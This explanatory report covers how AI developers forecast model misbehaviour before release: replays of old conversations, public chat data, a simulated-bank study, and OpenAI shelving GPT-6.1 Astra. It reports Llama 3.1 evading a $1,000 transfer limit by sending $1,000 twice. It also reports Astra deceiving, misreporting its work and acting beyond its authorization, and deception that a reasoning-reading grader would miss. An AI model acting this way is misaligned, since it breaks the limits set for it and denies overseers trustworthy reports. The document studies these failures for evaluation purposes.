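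The published figures come from forecasts that the researchers filed on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They had filed a first set on 6 March and improved their method after the release. The first set, the only one made entirely before release, didn't significantly beat either Challenging Prompts or the assumption of no change. The researchers then found and corrected two mistakes in their analysis, both of which had made their method look better than it was. To their credit, they disclose all of this in the paper.

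The observed rate is still based on a grader's flags. The same grader judged the replays and the real conversations, so if it wrongly flags 10 harmless responses in 100,000, it does so in both, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. As with estimates of misuse, this matters most for the rarest behaviours. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, so it would miss deception by a model that left its intentions out of that reasoning.

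The method also can't reliably find very rare disasters, such as a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Old conversations can't show what a model will do with abilities or tools that its predecessor lacked.

Agents are harder to replay, because what an agent does next depends on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI's researchers had a second model imitate the responses of the files and services, using about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's staff. A third model then had to pick the real session out of a pair. At first it chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time. With more context for the imitation, that rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce. This shows that GPT-5.4 could not reliably tell the imitation from the real session. It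 would be more useful to know how well forecasts for the next agent match what that agent does.

### Forecasts that outsiders can make but not check

Only OpenAI has its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public set of conversations that people contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older OpenAI models.

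Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 old public conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the company's private rates for the same behaviours. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95 per cent were within a factor of about 11. That is better than one might expect, since the conversations were old and many were very short. Outsiders can't usually see the models' reasoning, but hiding it from the grader made the average error only slightly larger. For six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. So the public data give the worst forecasts for agents, the systems that caused the incidents of 2026.

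An outside researcher could make such a forecast for any model on sale, but nobody outside the company could check it, because that requires access to users' private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll could measure the error only because they work at OpenAI, and their result may not hold for other companies' models.

They also put 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why. Perhaps everyday conversations reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Or perhaps Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up, in which case neither ranking says much about high stakes.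 (They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.)

A similar doubt arose in 2024, when Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general capability, so a developer could seem to make progress on safety simply by building a stronger model. That finding applied to the tests and models of the time, and newer figures don't follow such a neat pattern. OpenAI's rate of hateful content in use went from 11 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38, 18 and 39 with its successors. Steady improvement in ability doesn't explain those changes.

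### Attempts and effects

How often a model causes harm depends on the barriers around it as well as on the model itself. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to separate these two effects with a simulated bank. Its rules banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger payments to get round that limit. The researchers gave two openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, the same requests in three versions of the bank. In the first, the models could only write text. In the second, they could make transfers, and the software let violations through. In the third, they could make transfers, but the software blocked violations.

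When Llama 3.1 could only reply in text, it never gave an answer that broke the rules. With a working transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 63 per cent of the plainest scenarios. Asked to move $2,000, it explained in the text-only version that this was over the limit, but when it had the tool it sent $1,000 twice.

In scenarios that needed some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a banned transfer in 82 per cent of runs where the software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41 per cent of runs where it didn't. These figures come from separate runs, so they don't show that half of the attempts failed. They may also have been counted differently, because the paper describes 50 runs of each version, and 41 per cent of 50 isn't a whole number.

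The case for recording attempts holds regardless of that gap. In the blocked version, banned transfers never went through, so anyone who counted only outcomes would have scored the model as perfectly safe, even though it attempted one at almost every opportunity.

Suppose a bank's filter misses one in every 1,000 banned transfers. An agent that attempts a banned transfer in 82 per cent of its runs will complete 0.82 on average in 1,000 runs, and has a 44 per cent chance of completing none. An agent that attempts a banned transfer in 0.8 per cent of its runs will almost certainly complete none. Both may therefore have clean records after 1,000 runs, although the first would complete about a hundred times as many banned transfers if the filter failed. A log of attempts would show the difference within a day.

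The 82 per cent figure isn't a forecast, because the models are old, the only task was moving money, and Yu and colleagues designed many of the requests to put pressure on the rules.

### A decision based on unpublished tests

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own safety tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

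The model had become more capable but less inclined to behave safely. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. So the persistence that customers want may have been part of the problem, although OpenAI said it still had to investigate the cause.

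Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper didn't say which ones, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the scores, outsiders can't judge whether the model was slightly worse or much worse.

The decision is still evidence, because companies don't usually scrap a flagship product the day before their developer conference without a reason. OpenAI's managers probably believed the results, but their belief isn't a measurement of the model. They also had commercial reasons to hold it back, since an agent that misreports its work is a bad product and the company had been under scrutiny since July.

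Shelving a model also prevents the developer from learning whether the test was right about it. If a developer tests 50 models and shelves the 10 that do badly, it can later learn how many of the other 40 misbehaved, but not how many of the 10 would have been fine. A developer that shelves every model that does badly therefore can't show that its tests aren't too strict.

A model that passes tests may still behave badly in use. *GPT 6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to OpenAI drawing general conclusions about the earlier GPT-6 Astra's alignment from tests of everyday use. It argues that if the company means "better on the evals", it should say that. It also describes Astra as able to do real damage and hard to monitor. The difficulty of monitoring would make it less reliable to compare test results with real use later.

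On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after shelving an earlier version. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the shelved version had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work. To check that the new version is better, outsiders would need the scores of all three Astra models on the same two tests, and the score OpenAI requires for release. They would also need a forecast, filed before release, of how often the model will exceed its permissions in use, and someone other than OpenAI to count how often it does.
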